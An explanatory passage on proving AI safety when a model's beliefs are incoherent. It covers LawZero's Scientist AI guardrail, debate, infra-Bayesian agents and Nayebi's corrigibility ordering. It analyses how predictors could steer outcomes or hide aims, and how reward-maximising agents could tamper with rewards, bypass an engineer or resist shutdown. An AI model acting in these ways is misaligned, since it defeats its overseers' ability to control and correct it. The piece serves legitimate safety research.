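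Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the predictor's estimated log-odds of a specified harm by a threshold α or more. If α is 0.5, for instance, a rise from 1% to 2% is enough to block the answer, because it adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction. The guardrail can also compare the risk of harm from running a server script with the risk from not running it.

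### How contradictions raise the loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, J(Q), where Q is the predictor. Requirement 3.34 of the argument is that this loss is never negative and that

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query.

Here y is the statement, x is the context and Pₙ is the exact posterior after n records. The exact posterior is coherent (and logically omniscient), so a predictor whose answers contradict one another can't have a loss of zero.

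Suppose the predictor's estimates for an outdated and a current backup together imply a 0.8% chance of damage, but its direct answer is 0.3%. At least one of its answers must differ from the posterior. A loss that penalised this gap would push the two figures together, but the predictor could also close the gap by lowering both conditional estimates to 0.3%, so the loss must also reward fit with the data. Bengio and colleagues give no formula for such a loss, but they require it to give harm-related queries at least a minimum weight.

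A further premise, Assumption 4.13, is that the predictor converges to the posterior on most queries. As training continues, the fraction of queries in use on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin tends to zero. Cases where the predictor's probability of harm is below 1% but the posterior's is above 2% must then become increasingly rare, because each is an error of more than one percentage point. The assumption still allows large errors on a few unusual queries.

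Developers could get some warning that an estimate of harm is rough by querying the predictor about the exact posterior. "The exact posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical statement, so any doubt about it comes from limited computation rather than limited data. If the predictor assigns this statement a probability of only 70%, its estimate of harm is not yet precise enough to rely on.

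If the predictor converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail using that posterior would be safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. Bengio and colleagues offer this result as a fallback for readers who doubt their main theorem. A real predictor stops after a finite amount of training, and the main theorem is meant to cover every point during training.

### No reward for consequences

A predictor can be right by making its predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. A predictor of server failures might mislead engineers into causing the failures it had forecast. If developers kept whichever version had the best record in deployment, they would be selecting for this behavior.

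Requirement 3.36 therefore bans any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor based on the actual or expected results of people using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and developers may add later events to the data for a new training run. But developers may not choose between two trained versions by comparing their results in use, which is how companies often choose software.

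A stricter version of the requirement uses symmetry. For example, suppose a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at random, and a published forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must treat mirror-image situations alike. It can't pull the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It can still pull the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

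The exact posterior has this symmetry, but a predictor with lopsided errors may not. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry only of the training process and the loss, so that neither favours one of two mirror-image predictors over the other. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Theorem 5.26 sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise the fraction, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger it can become in any band. At every training step,

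probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All the figures in this illustration are invented:

| Loss band | Share of training runs | Dangerous per billion at the start | Training multiplies this by | Dangerous per billion after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 30% | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Low | 60% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average of the last column, weighted by each band's share of runs, is 910 per billion, or just under one in a million. R_shell is 10 per billion and C_bad is 1,000, so the theorem's bound is 10,000 per billion, or one in 100,000. The bound is higher than the true figure because it combines the worst fraction from one band with the worst multiplier from another. The proof generalizes this calculation. No band's fraction can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the weighted average of the fractions can't either.

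This step doesn't use convergence, the predictor's coherence or the uniqueness of the loss's minimum. It needs only a finite C_bad. With a finite number of bands, a large enough value always exists, because no fraction can exceed 100%. If C_bad were 100 million in the example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The premises about the posterior and about consequences are meant to make it plausible that both quantities are small.

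### Scattered and coordinated errors

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues calculate this rise with the exact posterior, which is coherent even if the predictor isn't. Contradictions among the predictor's answers therefore don't make it dangerous unless they lead to harm.

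Suppose the predictor's estimates are too high for some scripts and too low for others, with no common direction. These contradictions increase the loss, which may move the predictor into a different band. They can also cause individual accidents. For example, if the correct estimates for a script are 2% when it runs and 1% when it doesn't, a contradiction of 0.35 in log-odds, the average size of Claude Haiku 5.5's persistent contradictions in Potash's tests, could halve the apparent rise. The script would then pass a guardrail with an α of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

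The errors they want to rule out all understate harm on the queries that stand between a harmful plan and its success. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. The guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an indication of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar argument that predictors with aims of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

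This reasoning assumes that harm requires many errors together, but a single error may be enough to destroy the company's database. If 1,000 different scripts could each destroy it, and a predictor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance that it would approve at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. A predictor is defined as dangerous by the rise in harm alone, however many errors cause it. If the agent is likely to propose such scripts, most predictors could therefore count as dangerous, and R_shell would be close to 1. The theorem would still be true, but it would give the company no useful guarantee.

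Tests of coherence are also a poor way to find coordinated errors, because a predictor that consistently understates every risk can pass them. Such a predictor would have a positive loss only because its predictions differ from the posterior. A loss that in practice measured mostly consistency could therefore miss the errors that matter most.

### Why coordinated errors might be rare

An appendix supports the rarity claim with geometry. We can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query. The loss roughly fixes the arrow's length, while danger depends on how far it points along the dimensions that matter for harm. If all directions are equally likely, and m of the d dimensions matter, those m contain a fraction m/d of the squared length on average. The chance that they contain a larger fraction v or more is at most

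exp[−(d/2) × (v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], where b = m/d.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, so the average fraction is 1%. If danger requires 5%, the formula limits the share of dangerous predictors to about 10⁻⁸⁹⁶⁶. Early in training, when the errors are large, even the average 1% might be enough to cause harm, in which case the formula gives no limit.

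A real network's errors are more likely in some directions than others, because the same weights produce every answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if errors about harm lie along directions that barely change the loss. One misunderstanding can also make thousands of answers wrong. If one predictor in 1,000 within some band misreads a phrase that the chatbot uses in every harmful conversation, the dangerous fraction in that band could be one in 1,000 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

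The appendix also suggests starting a new network's answers near 50%, which would make very low estimates of harm unlikely. This would help a guardrail with a fixed limit of 1%. But the guardrail in the theorem compares the estimates of harm with and without releasing an answer. If both are near 50%, the apparent rise in harm is near zero and the guardrail releases the answer. An untrained predictor's answers are probably too vague to do damage, but a partly trained predictor might be worse. If it had learned chemistry but not what people do with its answers, the two estimates would be the same for every question about toxins, and the guardrail would release all of its answers to them.

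Even without a hidden plan, such a predictor's errors would all favour release because they have a common cause. The minimum weight on harm-related queries would raise its loss, but the theorem compares it only with other predictors that have the same loss. R_shell depends on how common such predictors are among those with that loss. If training usually passes through a stage that produces them, C_bad could be large.

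Potash's results hint that a model's contradictions more often vary from question to question than lean the same way on all of them. He divided each model's persistent contradictions into a lean shared by all the questions and a spread that differed between questions. In six of the seven models, the lean accounted for at most a sixth of the contradictions' squared size. Some kinds of question were exceptions. When a claim combined several linked parts and the evidence was in words instead of numbers, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 log-odds lower than its answers about the parts implied. A lean of that size would turn an estimate of 1% into 0.73%. A harmful plan with several steps has a similar structure, so a guardrail that used this model might understate the risk of many such plans at once.

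This evidence is indirect, because Bengio and colleagues don't propose building the predictor from a pretrained language model. They want it to learn only from data that separates claims from facts. But they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with their method as an experiment, which would allow a more direct comparison.

### Safe according to the posterior

Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could allow a disaster. Suppose the company's records contain no backup failure, and the posterior probability of one is 0.1%, while the true probability is 5%. The predictor would have zero loss and might not count as dangerous, although it would underestimate the risk to the database by a factor of fifty. Better data might correct this, but more training wouldn't, because it only brings the network closer to the posterior.

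The argument must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use. This doesn't follow from the limit on each answer, since small risks add up. With an A_safe of 0.1, for example, all the answers together must not raise a 1% chance of harm above about 1.1%. If the exact posterior would exceed this overall limit, nearly every predictor close to it probably would too. R_shell would then be close to 1, and successful training would produce a dangerous predictor.

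Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that use the predictor. They also concede that a network might have an aim in its weights that never appears in its explanations. They argue that such a network would have to understate harm on many queries in a coordinated way to do serious harm. Their argument therefore depends again on how rare such patterns are.

### Criticism and tests so far

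LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. Most outside criticism concerns Bengio's 2025 proposal, but some of it also applies here. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts in the world or makes assumptions about causes. One reply in the discussion is that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects.

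The guardrail needs causal knowledge because it has to estimate what releasing an answer would change. Potash's causal questions don't establish whether the models have that knowledge, because the questions included which factor to adjust for. Even with that information, DeepSeek V4-Pro made a mistake when estimating what share of batteries would keep most of their capacity if technicians charged them all slowly. The correct figure was 60.5%, but the model gave 67.4%, the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly.

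The same critic objects that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent. This objection applies less to the new design, because its predictor returns probabilities and a guardrail checks them before release. But other software can turn any predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the argument against hidden goals covers only the predictor, and that keeping people from adding such software is a matter of governance. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, or ready in time to matter.

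Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the search might have missed them. Researchers could investigate C_bad by checking whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network), predicts which networks are dangerous.

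LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained predictor in late November 2026, although the list was incomplete. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Engineers could then measure one predictor's coherence and accuracy, but they would have to train and examine many predictors to estimate how often training produces a dangerous one.

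## Can a guarantee be proved without assuming coherent beliefs?

The argument for Scientist AI allows for contradictions in the predictor, but it depends on two quantities nobody has measured. Other proofs deal with contradictions more directly. Some establish a limit on how much a contradiction of a given size can change a decision. Others replace the single probability distribution with something weaker, or give the agent values that make its credences hardly matter.

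### Limiting the damage

Suppose an agent has credences p₁, …, pₘ in m possible outcomes, whose utilities u₁, …, uₘ all lie between −B and B. The credences are incoherent, but each pᵢ is within ε of the probability qᵢ that some coherent distribution gives to the same outcome. Then

|Σ pᵢuᵢ − Σ qᵢuᵢ| ≤ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| × |uᵢ| ≤ mεB,

because each of the m terms in the middle is at most ε × B. The agent's expected utility is therefore within mεB of a coherent agent's.

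A theorem about coherent agents still holds for incoherent ones if its conclusion has a larger margin than this error. In the off-switch game, a coherent robot that is 70% sure of the engineer's approval assigns waiting a value 1.2 hours higher than acting at once. There are two outcomes, and no payoff is larger than 8 hours, so incoherence can change the value of each option by at most 2 × ε × 8 = 16ε hours and the gap between them by at most 32ε hours. The robot still waits if ε is below 3.75 percentage points, even if it uses different credences for the two options. This result applies only if the robot calculates both values from credences, not if it makes a quick overall guess, like the 7 hours that led the earlier robot to bypass the engineer.

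The table uses the average distances from coherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured for their most and least coherent models.

| | GPT-OSS-120B (ε = 0.002) | Mistral Small 3.2 (ε = 0.199) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the gap between waiting and acting | 4 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Largest error with two outcomes and $1 billion at stake | $4.1 million | $399 million |
| Number of outcomes at which the bound becomes empty | 968 | 11 |

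The first row protects the robot's decision to wait in one case but not the other. The second row shows the problem with extreme stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000, and the possible error is thousands of times larger, even for the more coherent model. The last row follows because expected utilities lie between −B and B, so a bound of 2B or more rules out nothing. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a server give more than a million outcomes. These figures also assume that ε stays the same as outcomes are added, but extra questions can increase the distance from coherence and never reduce it. A proof also needs a limit on ε in the case at hand, and an average over stock-market questions doesn't provide one.

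Part of the weakness comes from treating every credence as wrong by the full ε. Suppose the monitor that contradicted itself about the file-deleting script also gives consistent estimates for 1,000 unrelated mishaps. Its distance from coherence is still 0.28 percentage points, and multiplying that by all 1,006 estimates gives 2.85. But changes totalling only 0.017 would make the estimates coherent, so the error in the expected total cost is at most 0.017B. This total can also be measured, because a result that Kato credits to De Bona and Finger implies that it equals the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the limit applies to each bet separately instead of to all the bets together.

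Philosophers have long asked how to measure incoherence, since a scale would help explain how people, who can't be perfectly coherent, might approximate the ideal. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the guaranteed loss by the amount invested, counting either the agent's investment or the bookmaker's. The agent that pays 60 cents and 50 cents for $1 tickets on two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, is sure to lose 10 cents. If each side's investment is the sum of the most it could lose on each ticket, the agent invests $1.10 and the bookmaker 90 cents. The agent's rate of loss is then 9.1% and the bookmaker's rate of profit is 11.1%, while Andrews and Sarkar's method, which divides by the $2 of stakes, gives 5%.

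The choice matters more when there are many contradictions. If we divide the bettor's profit by the total stakes, ten separate contradictions of equal size score no worse than one, because the bettor gains nothing by spreading the money across them. This score suits a guardrail that compares a single estimate with a limit. If we instead limit each bet separately, the profits add up, which suits an expected cost that depends on many estimates.

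Reducing incoherence helps even if some remains. If the monitor moved each of its six answers about the script halfway to the repaired values, the bookmaker's guaranteed profit would halve. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have used results like this to argue that imperfect reasoners benefit from becoming more coherent.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) measures contradictions over time by comparing a system's present distribution with the average distribution it will have after updating. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event, a bettor can guarantee winning at most a fraction D / (1 + D) of the system's wealth. The monitor described earlier had a credence of 0.8% in damage but would on average move to 1.3% after reading the log, so D is 0.005 and the guaranteed loss is at most about 0.5% of its wealth.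 If utilities lie between −B and B, the difference between the two distributions changes any expected utility by at most 2DB, however many outcomes there are.

All these scores depend on which logical connections we count. If we count all of arithmetic, the sensible credences of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits of the unknown prime factor are a distance of 0.9 from coherence. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. An ε of 0.9 would make a safety proof's bound worthless, so the designers would have to say which connections their ε covers and argue that the others don't affect safety.

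### Judging by the worst distribution in a set

An agent can also decline to choose a single probability distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates this with a classic puzzle. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mixture of the two. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who puts it below 50% should prefer that urn when betting on black.

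A credal set explains a preference for the first urn. It is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains its boundary) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red has an expected value between $40 and $60. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value in the set values this bet at $40. It also values a bet on black at $40, but it values either bet on the first urn at $50.

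Every distribution in the set is coherent, but the agent's values for separate bets no longer have to sum to its value for the bets together. It values the two bets on the second urn at $40 each, although together they pay exactly $100. The worst case for a whole can be better than the sum of the worst cases for its parts, so the law of total expectation becomes an inequality. A proof that divides a problem into cases and adds up the results, like the one for the off-switch game, has to be redone.

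If a monitor reports ranges instead of a set, the ranges can contradict one another too. Suppose it puts the probability of damage between 0.5% and 1%, and the probability of each of the five mutually exclusive ways it could happen at 0.3% or more. The five then total at least 1.5%, so no distribution fits and a bookmaker can exploit the ranges. If each way instead has a range from 0.1% to 0.7%, some distributions fit, but none gives any way 0.7%, because the other four take up at least 0.4% of the 1% available. These ranges are still incoherent in the standard theory, developed by the statistician Peter Walley, which requires that for each end of each range, some distribution that fits all the ranges reaches it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, extend their measures of incoherence to ranges.

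Designers can build a set from contradictory answers by including every coherent distribution within some tolerance of them. For the monitor's original six answers, the tolerance must be at least 0.28 points, or the set is empty. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, the highest probability of damage in the set is 1.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the script. The set protects the company only if it contains the true probability.

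### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis can be a credal set. Such a hypothesis can make predictions about some things and none about others. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* repeats Kosoy's example of a hypothesis that every odd-numbered digit in a binary sequence is zero. The hypothesis contains all distributions with that property, whatever they imply about the even-numbered digits. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), some hypotheses make predictions about only one recommended action in each situation.

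This relaxes a premise of the Bayesian guardrail, which requires one of its theories to be exactly true. The monitor that kept switching between the theories that the rate is 40% and that it is 60% could instead use the single hypothesis "between 40% and 60%". That hypothesis is true when the real rate is 50%, and its worst case, 60%, doesn't understate the danger.

The theory also changes how an agent updates. With ordinary updating, an agent that judges by worst cases may abandon a plan it previously thought best. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by still counting the value the plan would have earned in cases an observation has ruled out. Suppose a plan earns 10 hours if the server log shows no warning, and the chance of a warning is 20% under one distribution and 60% under another. After seeing a warning, the agent scores a next step worth v hours as 0.2v + 8 under the first distribution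 and 0.6v + 4 under the second, and goes by the lower score. The whole plan, including that step, would have received the same two scores before the agent checked the log. With only one distribution, the added number is the same for every option, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a performance guarantee for a repeated game. In each round, a learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it, and the learner sees the result. The best action is the one with the highest worst-case value, V*, and the learner's regret after T rounds is

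R_T = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

For a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, there is an efficient algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The learner doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true or predict the adversary. But the true hypothesis must be in the learner's hypothesis class, and several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

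Kosoy would turn such a bound into a safety guarantee by choosing an objective on which dangerous behaviour scores badly, so that an agent that seized its off switch would violate the bound. *My take* suggests that this may hide the difficulty, because if an algorithm could develop its own goals, proving the bound would require addressing that problem directly. Kosoy replies that cryptographers also prove a protocol secure against every attack their assumptions allow, without listing the attacks. Even with a small average regret, an agent could still cause a disaster while learning. An earlier algorithm of Kosoy's avoids this by sometimes handing control to a human and otherwise taking only actions that it is fairly confident the human could take. It assumes that the human avoids irreversible mistakes.

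*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to measure what an agent loses by being cautious. One of two actions gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the action that was rewarded more often sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky, while an infra-Bayesian agent did not assign this a probability and considered the worst case.

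| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when danger was common, and far better than one with the wrong prior. When danger was rare, its typical regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The Bayesian agents in this experiment were perfectly coherent, so the results concern bad priors and don't show how either method handles contradictory beliefs.

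The drawbacks depend on which distributions the designers include in the set. If the set includes one in which every script destroys the database, all scripts look equally bad and the agent has no reason to prefer a harmless one. If the set leaves out the real danger, it gives no protection against it.

### Letting an opponent challenge the estimates

Another approach allows for conflicts among an AI's probabilities and uses a second AI to look for the ones that matter. In a debate, one AI defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims until a human can check one. A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing claims that are too hard to check. For example, it might say that a product of two huge primes is itself prime, then split the possible factors into several ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that one of these claims is false,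 but neither can efficiently find which one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second AI an easier job. This AI, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false claim. It only has to assign probabilities, and the first AI, the prover, earns rewards for showing that they are wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward that depends on how far this probability favours its answer.
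2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. If the combinations that make the main claim true have a different total from the probability it gave before, the prover gains the difference on average if it predicted the direction, and loses it if it predicted the opposite.
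4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives a 90% probability to the claim that a script is safe. The prover says this is too high and splits the claim into two parts, that the backup is current and that the script deletes only logs. If the estimator gives a 70% probability to both being true, the prover gains an average of 0.2 times a factor that grows each round, and the estimator loses the same amount.

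The theorem has two halves. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions. The second half says that for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

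(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a tolerance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 + η. Training that rewards the prover therefore favours correct answers, provided that η is well below 0.0008.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1%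 chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

Only the first half of the theorem requires stability. Without it, an estimator can defeat a correct argument by spreading small doubts over many subclaims, and the debate becomes less useful. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward still holds. (The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim separately.)

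The estimator needs coherence only within a round. In each round, it assigns a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of q subclaims. These probabilities must add up to 1, and software can enforce this by rescaling them. The estimator's answers in different rounds may conflict, as 90% and 70% do in the example, but this doesn't worsen its average result unless the prover predicts which way the answers will differ.

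The proof instead requires that the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth by any simple test, on average over the questions. To bound the reward in a round, the proof first replaces the estimator's subclaim answers with the true ones, which changes the average reward by less than some small δ. The true answers imply the true status of the main claim, so any remaining reward must come from predicting how the estimator's earlier probability differs from the truth. That reward is also less than δ. Adding these bounds over the debate gives η. Logical induction similarly tolerates contradictions that no efficient trader can exploit, but the standard here applies after a finite amount of computation.

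The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one with a procedure that needs to know the true answers, so a company would still have to find a usable estimator through training. The estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a prover that is right about thousands of harmless scripts but wrong about one that destroys the database would lose almost no reward.

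### Ranking safety above the task

Safety need not depend on accurate estimates if no possible benefit of the task can outweigh deference to people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise one expected reward. Such an agent earns nothing after it shuts down. It can tamper with its reward to fix it permanently at more than twice the highest genuine reward. It also earns a positive reward in some states that people consider catastrophic.

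In these conditions, no single reward function makes the agent corrigible in every environment. If continuing has positive expected value, the agent prefers it to shutting down. For example, genuine rewards might be at most 10 per step while tampering yields 21. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, tampering is worth 210 and honest work at most 100. An environment can also contain a valuable resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. The proof assumes a coherent agent with accurate expectations, so coherence does not solve the problem.

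Nayebi's alternative has five goals, in this order:

- **Deference:** wait for a human's decision instead of acting or shutting down alone.
- **Switch access:** avoid changing the probability that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** say nothing false.
- **Caution:** avoid changing what the agent expects it could achieve on a range of other goals.
- **Task:** do the job, with a reward between −B and B.

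The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety goals. A weighted sum is a single number, so the impossibility result can't rule out all single-number rewards. It applies to rewards under which shutdown earns nothing and the agent gains by tampering. It doesn't apply to the one-step theorem, where the agent is rewarded directly for deference and has no option to tamper.

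Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step problem always waits. With B = 1 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if the agent lies, has a large impact and fails at its task. Acting without permission scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The worst result of waiting beats the best result of acting, so the agent's credences about what will happen don't affect the comparison. The agent could even use contradictory credences for the two options, as long as the credences used for each option are non-negative and add up to 1.

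One step of this argument involves beliefs. The agent measures switch access by the change in its own credence that the switch works, and Nayebi assumes that waiting leaves this score at zero. If an incoherent agent's credence drifts while it waits, the score can fall by as much as 7 points, and waiting could then score lower than acting. Designers can fix this by giving deference more weight. With a weight of 14, waiting scores at least 14 − 7 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −5 and acting scores at most −14 + 6 + 1 = −7, so deference needs almost no coherence.

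The goal of caution depends on coherent beliefs, because the agent calculates its impact from its credences before and after it acts. If the wording of a question changes those credences, the calculated impact changes too. Even a perfectly coherent agent can do something irreversible and record no impact if its credences are mistaken.

A second theorem allows for learned goals and imperfect planning. The chance that the agent acts without permission, lies or records an impact is at most

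C × (planning error + 4 × goal error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the original five weights, and a smallest possible impact score of −0.5, C is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a limit of 3.2%. Incoherence that leads to bad choices counts as planning error, which the theorem measures by the agent's results instead of its beliefs. But the goal error must stay below its limit in *every* possible history. A network with a small average error may not satisfy that.

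The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows, because the limit contains the sum of 1/γᵗ over all steps, where γ is the discount factor. For ten steps and a γ of 0.3, this sum is about 73,000. The theorem also requires wider gaps between the weights, and when γ is above 0.5, Nayebi has to cap the rewards to achieve those gaps.

An agent that always waits is also only as safe as the person it waits for. In Nayebi's example, the agent defers perfectly, but its overseer approves everything, including an action that loses the overseer 2 points when shutting down would have lost 1. Someone also has to answer every request, which would be difficult for a company whose server agent proposes 100 scripts a day.

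## What if the agent's preferences are incoherent too?

Nayebi ranks safety above the task, which makes an agent's credences almost irrelevant, but the agent must still score its options on a single scale and choose the highest-scoring one. The off-switch game and utility indifference require this too. An agent with incoherent preferences has no such scale, and it may have no definite credences either.

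### One theorem for beliefs and values

In 1954 L. J. Savage showed how to work out both an agent's credences and its values from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a company's backup is out of date to one that pays $100 if it is current. Since the prizes are the same, the agent must consider an outdated backup more likely. If it is indifferent between the first ticket and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of $100, its credence that the backup is out of date is 0.7. Savage proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with a unique set of credences and a utility scale that is unique except for its zero and unit.

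One of these axioms requires that the choice between two such tickets not depend on the size of the prize. Suppose that when the prize is $100, the agent prefers the ticket that pays if the backup is outdated, but when the prize is $1,000, it prefers the ticket that pays if the backup is current. No single credence explains both choices, so if a proof uses P for the agent's credences, P doesn't refer to anything. The agent may still state a probability when asked, but that probability doesn't explain its choices.

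Even when the axioms hold, the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a value, so it stays the same if one is divided by ten and the other is multiplied by ten. If an agent refuses to run a script, engineers who see only the refusal can't tell whether the agent thinks the script has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 or a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million.

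Andrews points out that a model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito provides a test for this using investments. Suppose one asset pays out if the backup is outdated, another pays out if it is current, and the model values each extra dollar no more than the last. If the first asset becomes relatively more expensive, and the model buys more of it and less of the second, no fixed credences can explain its choices.

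### Does incoherence cost enough to disappear?

A money pump exploits incoherent preferences the way a Dutch book exploits incoherent credences. Suppose the company's agent can choose among three hosting firms, and it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by enough to pay $1 to switch. If it starts with A, it pays $3 to switch to B, then to C, then back to A. After 100 rounds it has lost $300.

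Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses by becoming expected-utility maximisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, using the example of someone who wastes time on taxi rides in a circle. If they are right, incoherence is a temporary problem. As AI systems improve, safety proofs will fit them better, but so will the theorems predicting that AI systems will resist shutdown.

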